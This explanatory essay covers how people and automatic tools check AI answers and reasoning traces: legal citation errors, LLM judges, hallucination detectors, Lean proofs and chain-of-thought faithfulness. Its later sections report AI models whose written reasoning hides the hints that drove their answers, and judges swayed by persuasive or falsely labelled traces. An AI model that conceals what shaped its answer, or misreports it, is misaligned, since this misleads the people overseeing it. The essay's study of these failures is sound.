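A checker may already have the right document and only need to find the relevant part. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three paragraphs that a keyword search had selected, and the third had a language model's explanation but no article.

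The paper reports overall accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted. Together, these determine the detection rate. If *D* is the detection rate and *S* the share of right answers accepted, then accuracy *A* and overall acceptance *C* are

$$A = 0.7S + 0.3D \quad\text{and}\quad C = 0.7S + 0.3(1-D)$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$D = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A - C}{0.6}$$

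The last two rows of this table come from that calculation:

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but people with explanations caught only about half as many wrong answers as people in the other two groups. Their overall accuracy stayed high because most answers were right and they accepted nearly all of those. Explanations had a similar effect in the experiment by Si and colleagues, where people often followed ChatGPT's mistakes.

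The result might have been better with honest explanations. The experimenters told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they prompted that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes argued against wrong ones. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to a one-sided defence that they believe is a check.

The selected paragraphs could leave out the passage that gave the correct detail, because the keyword search used the AI's answer as part of its query. Participants could choose only "correct" or "incorrect", and Irons and colleagues suggest that participants tended to reject an answer when the paragraphs didn't show whether it was right. This would explain why they rejected 16% of right answers. An "unknown" button would have let them go to the full article instead.

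The three groups were about equally accurate when the answer was a single fact, such as where a study took place. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. This analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense because three paragraphs or a short explanation can easily leave out some of the information needed for a summary.

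### When people say they check

Outside experiments, people decide for themselves when to look something up. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports a survey of users, mostly from Germany and Switzerland, in which 38% said they always verified what a chatbot told them, 51% selectively, and 11% never.

The 38% is hard to believe, because some people who claimed to verify everything also admitted relying on a chatbot's summaries without question. A global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which the paper cites, found that 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

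One respondent said they checked more when a mistake would have serious consequences, when they knew too little to judge the answer themselves, and when the answer seemed illogical. The first two are good reasons to check, but the third is a poor guide to factual errors, because a wrong launch date doesn't seem illogical. Others said they followed their gut feeling or checked only answers that looked wrong, which misses plausible hallucinations.

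### Real citations that don't support the claim

Looking up a source can show that it exists, but the checker still has to read it to see whether it supports the claim. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction for legal research. Suppose an answer says that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The answer is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right. It is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing.

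They count an answer as a hallucination if it is false or misgrounded. The *Miranda* answer is therefore a hallucination, although its conclusion is true and the case is real. Companies have used narrower definitions. LexisNexis advertised legal citations free of hallucinations, which was true only in the sense that the citations linked to real documents.

Researchers put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools that retrieve legal documents before writing an answer. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about one in three. A fourth researcher labelled 48 of the answers without seeing the original labels, and 85% of the new labels matched (kappa 0.77).

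These rates combine false statements with unsupported ones, so they don't show how often a real citation failed to support a claim. They also count whole answers, so a single error makes an answer count as a hallucination. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for error and gave the reader more to check. The tests took place in spring 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that they appear to cover older versions of the products.

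The individual mistakes are still useful examples of what a checker should look for:

| What the tool asserted | What the source shows | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court recognised players' full rights to content they made in the game Second Life | The court was describing an announcement by the defendant | Is this the court's view or a party's? |
| *People v. Lopez* supports the rule on vehicle searches from an earlier case, *Arturo D.* | *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.* | Is the rule still in force? |
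| Missouri made unauthorised camping on state land a crime, citing *Byrd v. State* | In *Byrd*, the state's Supreme Court struck that law down | What did the court decide? |
| The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that using interest from pooled client accounts for charity was automatically a "taking" of property | A panel of the court held this, but a larger group of its judges overruled it | Which decision prevails? |

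Every case in the table exists, and searching any of them for the tool's key terms could well turn up a matching passage. *Byrd*, for example, does discuss the camping law, but the reader has to read as far as the decision to learn that the law is no longer valid.

A missing citation can also be a warning. Magesh and colleagues found several statements from Westlaw's tool that relied on overruled cases but cited nothing. They suspect that the tool wrote the statements and then left out the citations because Westlaw had flagged the cases as bad law. If so, readers got no link for some of the claims that most needed checking.

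Court records don't show how common such mistakes are, because they include only the mistakes that someone caught, and a nonexistent case is much easier to catch than a misread one. A database by the researcher Damien Charlotin, described by UNC Law Library, listed 1,058 US cases involving improper use of AI in court filings by early June 2026. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most frequent type of error, with misrepresented precedents and false quotations also common. Misreadings can make up a large share of the errors found when a filing is examined closely. For *Mata v. Avianca*, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

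### A worked legal example

Suppose a lawyer asks how much a borrower convicted of mortgage fraud in a US federal court must repay. The lender advanced $200,000. It later took the house, then worth $150,000, and sold it for $110,000. A model answers in four steps:

1. The borrower owes what the lender lost, minus any part of it that the lender has got back.
2. In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court established that receiving the collateral counts as getting back part of the loan money.
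3. The lender received a house worth $150,000.
4. The borrower owes $200,000 minus $150,000, which is $50,000.

The scenario is invented, but Westlaw's tool did make the claim in step 2. The subtraction is correct and the house was worth $150,000, so nothing looks wrong on a first reading.

Step 2 contains two claims, that the case exists and that it established this rule. The second can be rewritten to stand alone: "In *Robers v. United States*, 572 U.S. 639 (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a lender gets back part of its money when it receives the collateral." The best evidence for checking both claims is the opinion itself rather than another AI summary of it. The citation leads to a real case, which supports the first claim. The second is contradicted on page 642, where the Court explains that the property returned refers to the property the banks lost "and not to the ...".

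What the banks lost was money, so the borrower gets credit for the $110,000 from the sale and owes $90,000. The $50,000 in step 4 is an inherited error. Correcting the rule also changes which fact is relevant. The $150,000 valuation in step 3 is true but misapplied, because the calculation needs the sale price.

The lawyer then has to ask whether *Robers* applies to the case. It concerns restitution under a federal statute, which is money a court orders a convicted person to repay to victims. If the lender were suing over an unpaid debt under state law, the rule in *Robers* might not apply, even if it were described accurately. The lawyer should also look for later decisions or changes to the statute, since these would not appear in a 2014 opinion.

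### True rules applied wrongly

*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) gave models the relevant legal rules along with each multiple-choice question about US civil procedure. Annotators examined 537 reasoning steps from four models and found 115 misinterpretations but only eight factual hallucinations. "Misinterpretation" is a broad category that covers misunderstanding a rule, applying it wrongly or incompletely, and ignoring part of the facts.

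In one question, Marla has moved from Montana to Denver for a two-year course. She is thinking of working there afterwards, or of dropping out and looking for a job there. Her legal home is Colorado if she lives there and intends to stay indefinitely. Many models answer that it is still Montana because the course lasts only two years. The course length and the rule are both correct, but the models wrongly take "indefinitely" to mean "permanently". Legally, it is enough that Marla has no definite plan to leave.

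The models probably produced few factual hallucinations because the test gave them the rules. They didn't need to recall any law or find any cases, so they had less opportunity to invent something. The result therefore doesn't show that fabrication is rare in ordinary legal research, though it does show that models can misapply rules even when given the right sources. The models tested are also old.

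Finding a misapplied rule takes more expertise than finding a false fact. According to Mishra and colleagues, an annotator can spot a factual hallucination by comparing the step with the supplied text, but needs the expert's answer to recognise a misinterpretation. Their four annotators were students who had the expert answers, and each trace still took 30 to 60 minutes. Three of them labelled ten traces separately and agreed well (average kappa 0.82), though they might have agreed less without the expert answers.

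Some traces reached the right answer from a flawed premise. In the paper's main results, models chose the right option about 27 percentage points more often than they chose it with error-free steps. That figure comes from an automatic evaluator based on GPT-4o. In the smaller sample that people labelled, the gap was about 12 points. The evaluator's mistakes may explain part of the difference, because it wrongly flagged 6% to 14% of sound steps, depending on the model, and one flagged step fails the whole trace.

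A medical fact can also be true but not apply to the patient. Suppose a parent asks how to treat a nine-year-old who has flu and a fever, and a model reasons that aspirin reduces fever and so recommends it. A checker can confirm in any reference work that aspirin reduces fever. But doctors advise against giving it to children with viral infections because it is linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare condition that can damage the brain and liver. The checker also has to consider whether the drug is suitable for this patient, given the child's age, other illnesses, other medicines and the dose.

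Someone without medical training may confirm a general fact without learning that it has an exception. Even the physicians who edited AI-written replies to patients missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts. A reader who can establish that a treatment works, but not whether it is safe for this patient, should mark the fact as supported and its applicability as unknown, and ask a doctor or pharmacist before acting on it.

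## Combining automatic checkers with human judgement

A reader can look up one court case by hand, but a reasoning model's trace may contain more than a hundred claims. An automatic checker, a program or model that flags suspect steps for a person to review, can go through the trace first. It saves work only if it finds most of the errors without flagging too many sound steps, and if people still use their own judgement after seeing the flags.

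### ReasonDiag, from trace to red marks

Before building ReasonDiag, Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users, who looked for errors in a sample trace. Several complained that the trace was long and badly organised. Some checked it by searching the web or comparing it with what they already knew. One wanted a tool that would review each step and flag possible errors, which ReasonDiag is meant to do.

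Once ReasonDiag has divided a trace into checkable sentences and built a premise tree, it checks facts and inferences separately.

To check facts, a program called Loki breaks a step into smaller queries, searches the web and sorts the results into supporting, refuting and irrelevant evidence. If the sources conflict or the search finds nothing, ReasonDiag flags the step as a factual error. This policy catches more errors, but it treats a step as false even when its truth is unknown.

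For the inferences, GPT-5 translates the premises and the conclusion into formulas, and then into code for Z3, a program that works out whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. The standard way to test whether a conclusion *C* follows from premises *P*₁ to *P*ₙ is to add the opposite of the conclusion and look for a contradiction:

$$C \text{ follows} \iff P_1 \wedge \dots \wedge P_n \wedge \neg C \ \text{ has no solution}$$

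Let *L* be the launch year and *G* the gap. If the premises are *L* = 1992 and *G* = 2025 − *L*, the conclusion *G* = 33 follows, because *G* is 33 whenever both premises are true. *G* = 35 does not follow, because *L* = 1992 and *G* = 33 satisfy the premises but not the conclusion. If the trace never stated how to calculate the gap, *G* could be anything, and even *G* = 33 would not follow.

Chen and colleagues write that any logical leap or unstated assumption makes the constraints unsatisfiable. In the standard test, a gap leaves them satisfiable, so it is unclear exactly what their code checks with Z3. This matters because a test that looks only for contradictions would pass any conclusion compatible with the premises, even one that does not follow from them. Z3 also checks only the formulas that GPT-5 wrote. If GPT-5 mistranslates a step, Z3's result is correct for the formulas but may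 be wrong for the original step.

The display shows the steps as circles along a line, with errors in red and red arcs running from each error to the later steps that depend on it. A second view groups the steps into sections and uses a green circle with a red outline to mark a step that passes its own checks but depends on a step that failed, such as the subtraction in the Hubble trace. The user can click a flagged step to see the evidence against it or the premises it relies on, and then decides whether the flag is right.

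A mathematics undergraduate tried this on a 97-step calculation. The final answer had a red outline, so the student followed the tool's red links back to a subtraction. The student then worked out that the model had never reduced the thousands digit, although the text of the trace mentioned borrowing one from it.

### How much work the flags create

Chen and colleagues tested the pipeline on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, which people with postgraduate training had labelled. They compared it with GPT-5 running on prompts from two earlier projects, BIG-Bench Mistake and DeltaBench. The last two columns of this table show what the scores would mean for a trace with ten errors:

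| Checker | Recall | Precision | Errors found | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.801 | 0.306 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5, BIG-Bench prompt | 0.658 | 0.432 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5, DeltaBench prompt | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.4 | 7.6 |

At these rates, ReasonDiag raises about 11 more flags than the better baseline, and only one or two of those point to real errors. Chen and colleagues argue that the extra flags are worthwhile because a missed error can send the user back to searching the whole trace. That is reasonable if someone will rely on every step, but a casual reader may not want to dismiss seven more false alarms for each extra error found.

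ReasonDiag's advantage in recall is also uncertain. It found a larger share of the errors than the better baseline in seven of the 13 traces, the same share in three and a smaller share in three. A paired t-test on the differences gives p ≈ 0.10.

The figure of 18 false flags describes a hypothetical average trace, because the scores are averages over traces. Precision on individual traces ranged from 0.05 to 0.79. At 0.79, eight correct flags would come with about two false ones. The precision of 0.05 comes from the trace with 154 statements, where ReasonDiag found every error. At that precision, the trace had at most eight errors, and the baseline's recall of 0.71 then implies that it found five out of seven. To find all seven, ReasonDiag must have flagged at least 128 statements, so a user who checked every flag would have read nearly the whole trace.

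However, many false flags come in runs. About 44% of them fell on steps that inherited a supposed error from an earlier one. In one trace, ReasonDiag flagged 18 steps in a row after it rejected the true statement that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers, because its search had found a similar but different claim. A person who recognises the statement as true can dismiss all 18 flags together, which takes less effort than checking each one, but a person who doesn't could easily reject a whole line of sound reasoning.

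Sixteen people then tried ReasonDiag on two traces, after a guided tour of its features. On a seven-point scale, they gave it an average of 6.25 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether a solution was correct. They rated it lower for how clearly it showed errors spreading (5.44), and one said they could not tell which steps were connected once many lines crossed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the tool helps people find errors better than plain text does, but the study had no plain-text group for comparison, and the ratings measure participants' opinions rather than how many errors they found.

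### Judges that a trace can persuade

A simpler kind of checker is a language model that reads the answer and gives a verdict. Showing such a judge the reasoning as well ought to help. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested this with ten judges, which rated the same answers with and without the trace behind them. For one set of 500 factual questions, the small model Qwen3-8B supplied the answers and got only 23.2% right. The paper gives the judges' mistakes as shares of all answers. Converted to shares of the wrong and right answers, they look like this:

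| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | With trace | Right answers rejected, answer only | With trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 92% | 10% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weak judges accepted nearly everything once they saw a coherent trace. In one example, the trace had the wrong album for Green Day's song "21 Guns", followed by a consistent story about an invented woman in its video.

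Tu and colleagues report that strong judges sometimes use the trace effectively, and Claude's overall agreement with the correct labels rose from 75.8% to 84.0% with the trace. But most of the answers were wrong, so a judge could improve its score just by becoming stricter. Rejecting every answer would have scored 76.8%. The gap between the share of right answers Claude accepted and the share of wrong ones it accepted fell from 62 percentage points to 48, while DeepSeek's gap rose from 46 to 52. The trace therefore mainly made Claude stricter, and it rejected almost half of the right answers.

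Traces could persuade strong judges too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, every judge approved more of them after reading its traces. Judges also reacted to irrelevant changes. In a further test, GPT-4o approved 48.6% of answers with their original traces, but only 18.4% when the experimenters added four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, to the start of the trace. Adding the same kind of statements to the end lowered approval only to 39.2%.

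The judge models are now old, and they had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them easier to sway. The results are still a warning against asking a small, cheap model whether a trace looks right.

### Checkers that read the answer instead of the steps

Some detectors give each response a suspicion score rather than a verdict. The usual measure of such a detector is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one:

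$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(\text{score of a wrong response} > \text{score of a right response})$$

An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. A detector with a high AUC may still be relying on the final answer rather than evaluating the reasoning. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. FORCE replaces the final answer with the correct one and leaves the reasoning unchanged, so the Hubble trace would still give the launch year as 1992 but end with "The answer is 35 years." REMOVE deletes the line that announces the answer. A detector that judges the steps should still separate good traces from bad ones after either change.

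Many detectors could not. RACE, which is meant to evaluate reasoning paths as well as answers, had an AUC of 24% under FORCE and 59% under REMOVE on graduate-level science questions answered by the model Gemma 3 27B. Another detector, which measures how closely several sampled answers agree in meaning, scored exactly 50% under FORCE on competition mathematics for all five models tested, because FORCE had made every sampled answer the same.

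REMOVE is a weaker test than it seems, because the answer often appears in the working too. Without its last line, the Hubble trace still contains "2025 minus 1992, which is 33". The agreement detector reached an AUC of 80% under REMOVE for one model, but it may have used leftover answers like this one.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also propose their own detector, TRACT, which counts signs of unsettled reasoning such as a growing number of hedges, irregular step lengths and little shared vocabulary between samples. It was more stable under both tests, largely because it discards the answer lines before counting. They acknowledge that TRACT doesn't verify any step. A false date stated confidently would leave few of the signs it looks for.

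Detectors that read a model's internal activity have a related problem. In *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on Qwen3-8B's internal state, with and without a reasoning trace, using its answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. For the same answers, including the trace sometimes made wrong ones harder to detect. They suggest that variations in style obscure the signal. To address this, they alter the model's internal state slightly at the end of the trace and see whether the answer changes, on the theory that false answers are less stable. Even if a detector trained this way flags the number 33, it can't show a reader that the launch date is the problem.

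*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of what model judges rely on. It collected 237 solutions to very hard physics questions, in which any errors were ones the models had made themselves. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but a mistake in the reasoning. Eight models looked for the first false step, sometimes after being given the correct answer.

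Knowing the answer raised the average detection rate by 30 percentage points when the solution's answer was wrong. It didn't improve detection in the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through a flawed step, although the instructions warned that a right answer doesn't make the reasoning sound.

Yeadon and colleagues then took solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the models that those answers were "known correct". On average, the models flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when given no answer. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of them when given no answer, but 19% when given the false one. In 98 of the 177 cases where a model had previously named the exact faulty step, it now passed the solution.

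The opposite trick also misled the models. When the experimenters gave them a sound solution alongside a wrong answer presented as correct, the rate at which the models flagged nonexistent errors rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new flags blamed a step inside the reasoning instead of the conclusion.

This can happen without any deception, because answer keys contain mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues found that 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely had a faulty reference answer. Someone using a model to check the reasoning behind an answer should therefore first ask without supplying the expected answer.

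### Detecting an error and locating it

Without the reference answer, the models in the physics experiment differed enormously:

| Model | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 17.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 92.2% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash has the highest detection rate because it flagged nearly every solution. A flag from Fable 5 is much stronger evidence of an error, but Fable 5 still passed more than a quarter of the flawed solutions.

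Locating the error was harder than detecting it. The eight models averaged 26% for localization accuracy and 62% for detection rate. Part of the gap reflects disagreement about where an error begins. In a pilot, pairs of human annotators chose the same step only 43% of the time. The models' average localization accuracy rose to only 38% on the 19 solutions for which the human annotation, a separate annotation by language models and the final label all agreed on the step.

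Automatic checkers also have trouble finding the exact mistake in records of AI agents' work. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), six models identified the first mistake in 7% to 27% of software engineering runs. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 22% of them but came within three steps in 49%. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 missed the decisive step in about half of failed runs, though they were shown at most 1,500 characters of each step. A person checking a flagged step should treat it as a rough location and read the steps around it.

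Using several checkers helps because they miss different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, which human readers also tend to miss.

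Litvak did not measure false positives, which also add up when checkers are combined. If two independent checkers each flag 10% of sound steps, a reader who reviews every step flagged by either one will see 19% of the sound steps. Pooling their flags therefore suits work where a missed error would do serious harm.

In *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, models judged other models' proofs competently but their own poorly. One system therefore had a second model write eight critiques of the first model's proof. If the second model judged the proof correct in no more than four of them, the system submitted the second model's own proof instead. The system solved 71% of the 300 problems. Someone with access to two chatbots could ask one to criticise the other's reasoning.

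### How flags change what people check

A checker's score shows how well it works alone, but the result also depends on the person using it. Let *R* be the share of errors that the checker flags, *h* the share of those that the reader confirms, and *u* the share of unflagged errors that the reader finds anyway. The combined detection rate is

$$D = Rh + (1-R)u$$

Suppose a reader finds 60% of errors without help, and a checker flags 80% of all errors. If the reader confirms 90% of the correct flags and still finds 60% of the errors the checker misses, together they catch 84%. If the reader stops looking at unflagged steps, they catch 72%. If false alarms also lead the reader to dismiss 30% of the correct flags, they catch 56%, which is less than the 60% the reader finds alone.

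Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested several ways to help paid online raters at Google DeepMind decide whether single sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. An AI fact-checker with web search got 87.7% of 1,918 sentences right, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for their majority vote.

People were still useful for the 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence. There the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. On the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92.4% of the time. If people handle the uncertain sentences and the AI handles the rest, overall accuracy is

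$$\frac{1638 \times 0.924 + 280 \times 0.713}{1918} \approx 0.893$$

This is a small but significant gain over the AI alone. It depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, and the confidence many chatbots state may not be.

A further experiment tested whether the AI could also help people check those 280 sentences. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of its work: the search results, selected quotations from web pages, its reasoning, its verdict, its confidence, or some combination. One group saw opposing arguments. Only the search results with quotations significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. They helped when the AI's verdict, which these raters did not see, was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters) and did not lower accuracy when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5%).

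Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. This fits the experiments in which one-sided explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. It suggests that a checker should show its evidence before its verdict, for example by showing the launch record before labelling a launch date false.

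Jain and colleagues report that showing raters evidence raised the combined system's accuracy further, from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this gain, because the raters who saw the evidence worked in a later round. By the final round, unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the combined system reached 90.3% without any assistance for the raters. Evidence no longer helped these practised raters, and the full display with verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

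Other results on assisted checking are mixed. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of other models' output, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. They were more accurate and faster with an assistant that cited the case documents, saving between 24% and 34% of the time on most legal requirements. Each requirement can be checked against a particular document, so the citations showed reviewers where to find the evidence. The study compared assisted reviewers with unaided ones, so it doesn't show whether the reviewers improved on the assistant's own judgements.

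### Verdicts or neutral prompts

A checker can also prompt people to examine an answer without giving a verdict. Thinking-box, a design described by KAIST Wonder Lab (2026), uses a list of common hallucination patterns to add a short prompt to each sentence of a chatbot's answer, but never states whether the sentence is correct. For the false sentence "Hubble launched in 1992", a prompt might read "Does a source confirm this date?" True sentences would have prompts too.

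Sixteen people used the system in a study that compared it with LLM-box, in which a model gives verdicts. KAIST Wonder Lab reports that the prompts made people significantly better at filtering out distorted claims, but took more time and effort than verdicts. It also says the system builds lasting habits of checking, though 16 people is a small sample for that conclusion.

A uniform prompt doesn't draw attention away from errors the checker missed, but it also doesn't save any reading. In a trace with 154 checkable statements, a prompt on every line would probably become tiresome, and people might start to ignore it.

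Earlier studies of similar prompts give only modest support. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025), 20 people used an AI search tool with cues that asked them to reflect. Some said in interviews that a cue had made them wonder where the answers came from. But *It makes you think* (2025), which placed short critiques beside AI output, found no significant difference in people's actions (155 with the critiques and 152 without). People may feel more reflective without checking any more than before.

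A reader could go through a short answer line by line with neutral prompts and form an opinion before seeing the automatic checker's flags. For a long trace, it makes more sense to start with the flags and then read the unflagged steps that the answer depends on. No experiment described here tests either procedure.

### Machine-checked proofs in Lean

Some arguments can be written in a form that a program can check, so people don't have to check the steps. Lean is a programming language in which an author writes a mathematical statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every inference follows from the definitions, the stated assumptions and the rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the proof, or on how convincing it sounds.

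Automatic checkers still miss errors in proofs written in ordinary language. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) asked models to judge proofs written by other models, and to locate and explain any mistake. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did this correctly for only 55.8% of the invalid proofs. If the same arguments were written in Lean, the kernel would reject a proof with a faulty step.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose that a model presents a proof of this statement:

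```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (big : n > 2) (even : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ p + q = n
```

The last line means that there are natural numbers *p* and *q* such that *p* is prime and *p* + *q* = *n*. It omits the condition `Nat.Prime q`, so *q* doesn't have to be prime, and the proof is trivial with *p* = 2 and *q* = *n* − 2. Lean will accept that proof, but the theorem isn't Goldbach's conjecture, even though it has the right name.

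Definitions can cause the same problem less visibly. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning. A reviewer must also check that the proof adds no unwarranted axioms and contains no `sorry`, the keyword that lets an author leave a gap. These checks require someone who knows both Lean and the subject, but that person examines one statement and its definitions instead of every step of a long proof.

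The guarantee doesn't cover an ordinary-language explanation that comes with the proof, because the explanation may describe a different argument. Formal proof also works only for claims that people can state exactly, such as theorems and properties of software. Like Z3, Lean takes facts such as a launch date as given.

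## When the visible steps are not how the model reached its answer

The proof checker Lean accepts a valid proof even if the model guessed the theorem first and found the steps afterwards. Readers can check the facts and inferences in a reasoning trace the same way, without asking how the model produced them. But people also read a trace as a report of how the model reached its answer, and that report is useful only if it matches the process the model used, a property called process faithfulness.

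Suppose a user writes, "I'm fairly sure it's 33, but how many years passed between Hubble's launch and 2025?" The model replies that Hubble launched in 1992 and that 2025 minus 1992 is 33. The launch date is wrong, so the reasoning doesn't support the answer. The steps may also misrepresent how the model reached 33. It may have settled on that number because the user suggested it, then picked a date to fit, and nothing in the trace would show this.

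### Which checks need a faithful trace

Yu and colleagues treat checking a trace's statements and testing whether they determined the answer as separate tasks. Most of the checks in earlier sections belong to the first task:

| Question | How to answer it | Must the trace be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Did Hubble launch in 1992? | Look up the launch | No |
| Does 33 follow from 1992 and 2025? | Redo the subtraction | No |
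| Does the cited case support the legal claim? | Read the court's opinion | No |
| Did the model read the case first, or add the citation afterwards? | Read the trace, or a log of the documents the system opened | Yes, unless there is a log |
| Did the model work out 33, or guess it and then justify it? | Read the trace, or run experiments on the model | Yes, unless someone runs the experiments |

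A reader can find fabricated knowledge, misapplied knowledge and reasoning errors in an unfaithful trace because they are faults in the argument. An unfaithful trace can also be a good argument. For example, Claude set out the Euclidean algorithm after it had found the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The steps were a post-hoc explanation, but they still proved that the answer was 21.

Faithfulness matters when someone wants to know why the model went wrong. If the user's suggestion produced the 33, correcting the launch date fixes this answer but not the cause, and the next confident user may get another wrong number. Faithfulness also matters when readers can't check every step and take careful-looking work as a sign that the answer is reliable, because they are assuming that the work produced the answer.

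Readers probably can't recognise an unfaithful explanation by looking at it. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and others in which people who saw the explanations in isolation trusted responses as much when the explanations were unfaithful as when they were genuine.

A flaw in an unfaithful trace is also weaker evidence against the answer. A model might correctly recall that Hubble was 35 years old in 2025 and then write a faulty calculation to justify it. The reader should reject the calculation, which leaves the answer without support but doesn't show that it is wrong.

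### Planting a hint

One way to test faithfulness is to plant a hint in the question and see whether the answer changes and whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin, Michael and colleagues made this approach well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Lanham, Chen and colleagues describe that work in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). By their account, the models were shown worked examples that favoured a particular answer. The models' answers followed this bias, but their reasoning gave a different explanation and didn't mention the examples.

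The test needs a comparison without the hint, because a model may choose the hinted answer anyway. Let *b* be the share of runs in which the model gives that answer without the hint, and *h* the share with it. If the hint never drives the model away from the answer, the share of hinted answers that are due to the hint is

$$\frac{h-b}{h}$$

If the model answers 33 in 10% of runs without the user's suggestion and in 40% of runs with it, the suggestion accounts for three-quarters of the 33s in the second group. A faithful trace should mention the suggestion in those three-quarters.

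*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much larger test, which covered 11 models in December 2025. It used multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints were claims that a user who was usually right believed the answer was B, and others were tags that marked B as verified.

The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials when given an ordinary instruction to think step by step. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. When they were asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, their answer was yes in 99.4% of trials. Mehta concludes that models see influential information but choose not to report it.

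The data don't establish this, because the 20.7% covers all the trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint. If a model is given a false tag but works out the right answer, its steps can leave out the tag without omitting anything that determined the answer. The paper reports that models followed 45.5% of the hints about a user's opinion and mentioned 43.6%. If both figures describe the same trials, anywhere from 4% to 100% of the followed hints could have gone unmentioned, depending on how many of the mentions came from trials in which the model followed the hint.

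The follow-up question is also weak evidence. The hint was still in the conversation, so the model could have found it when asked. Its reply is an explanation after the fact and can't show what it noticed earlier. For GPT-5.2, even the original 2.0% applies only to the reasoning in the visible response, because OpenAI doesn't release the model's raw trace.

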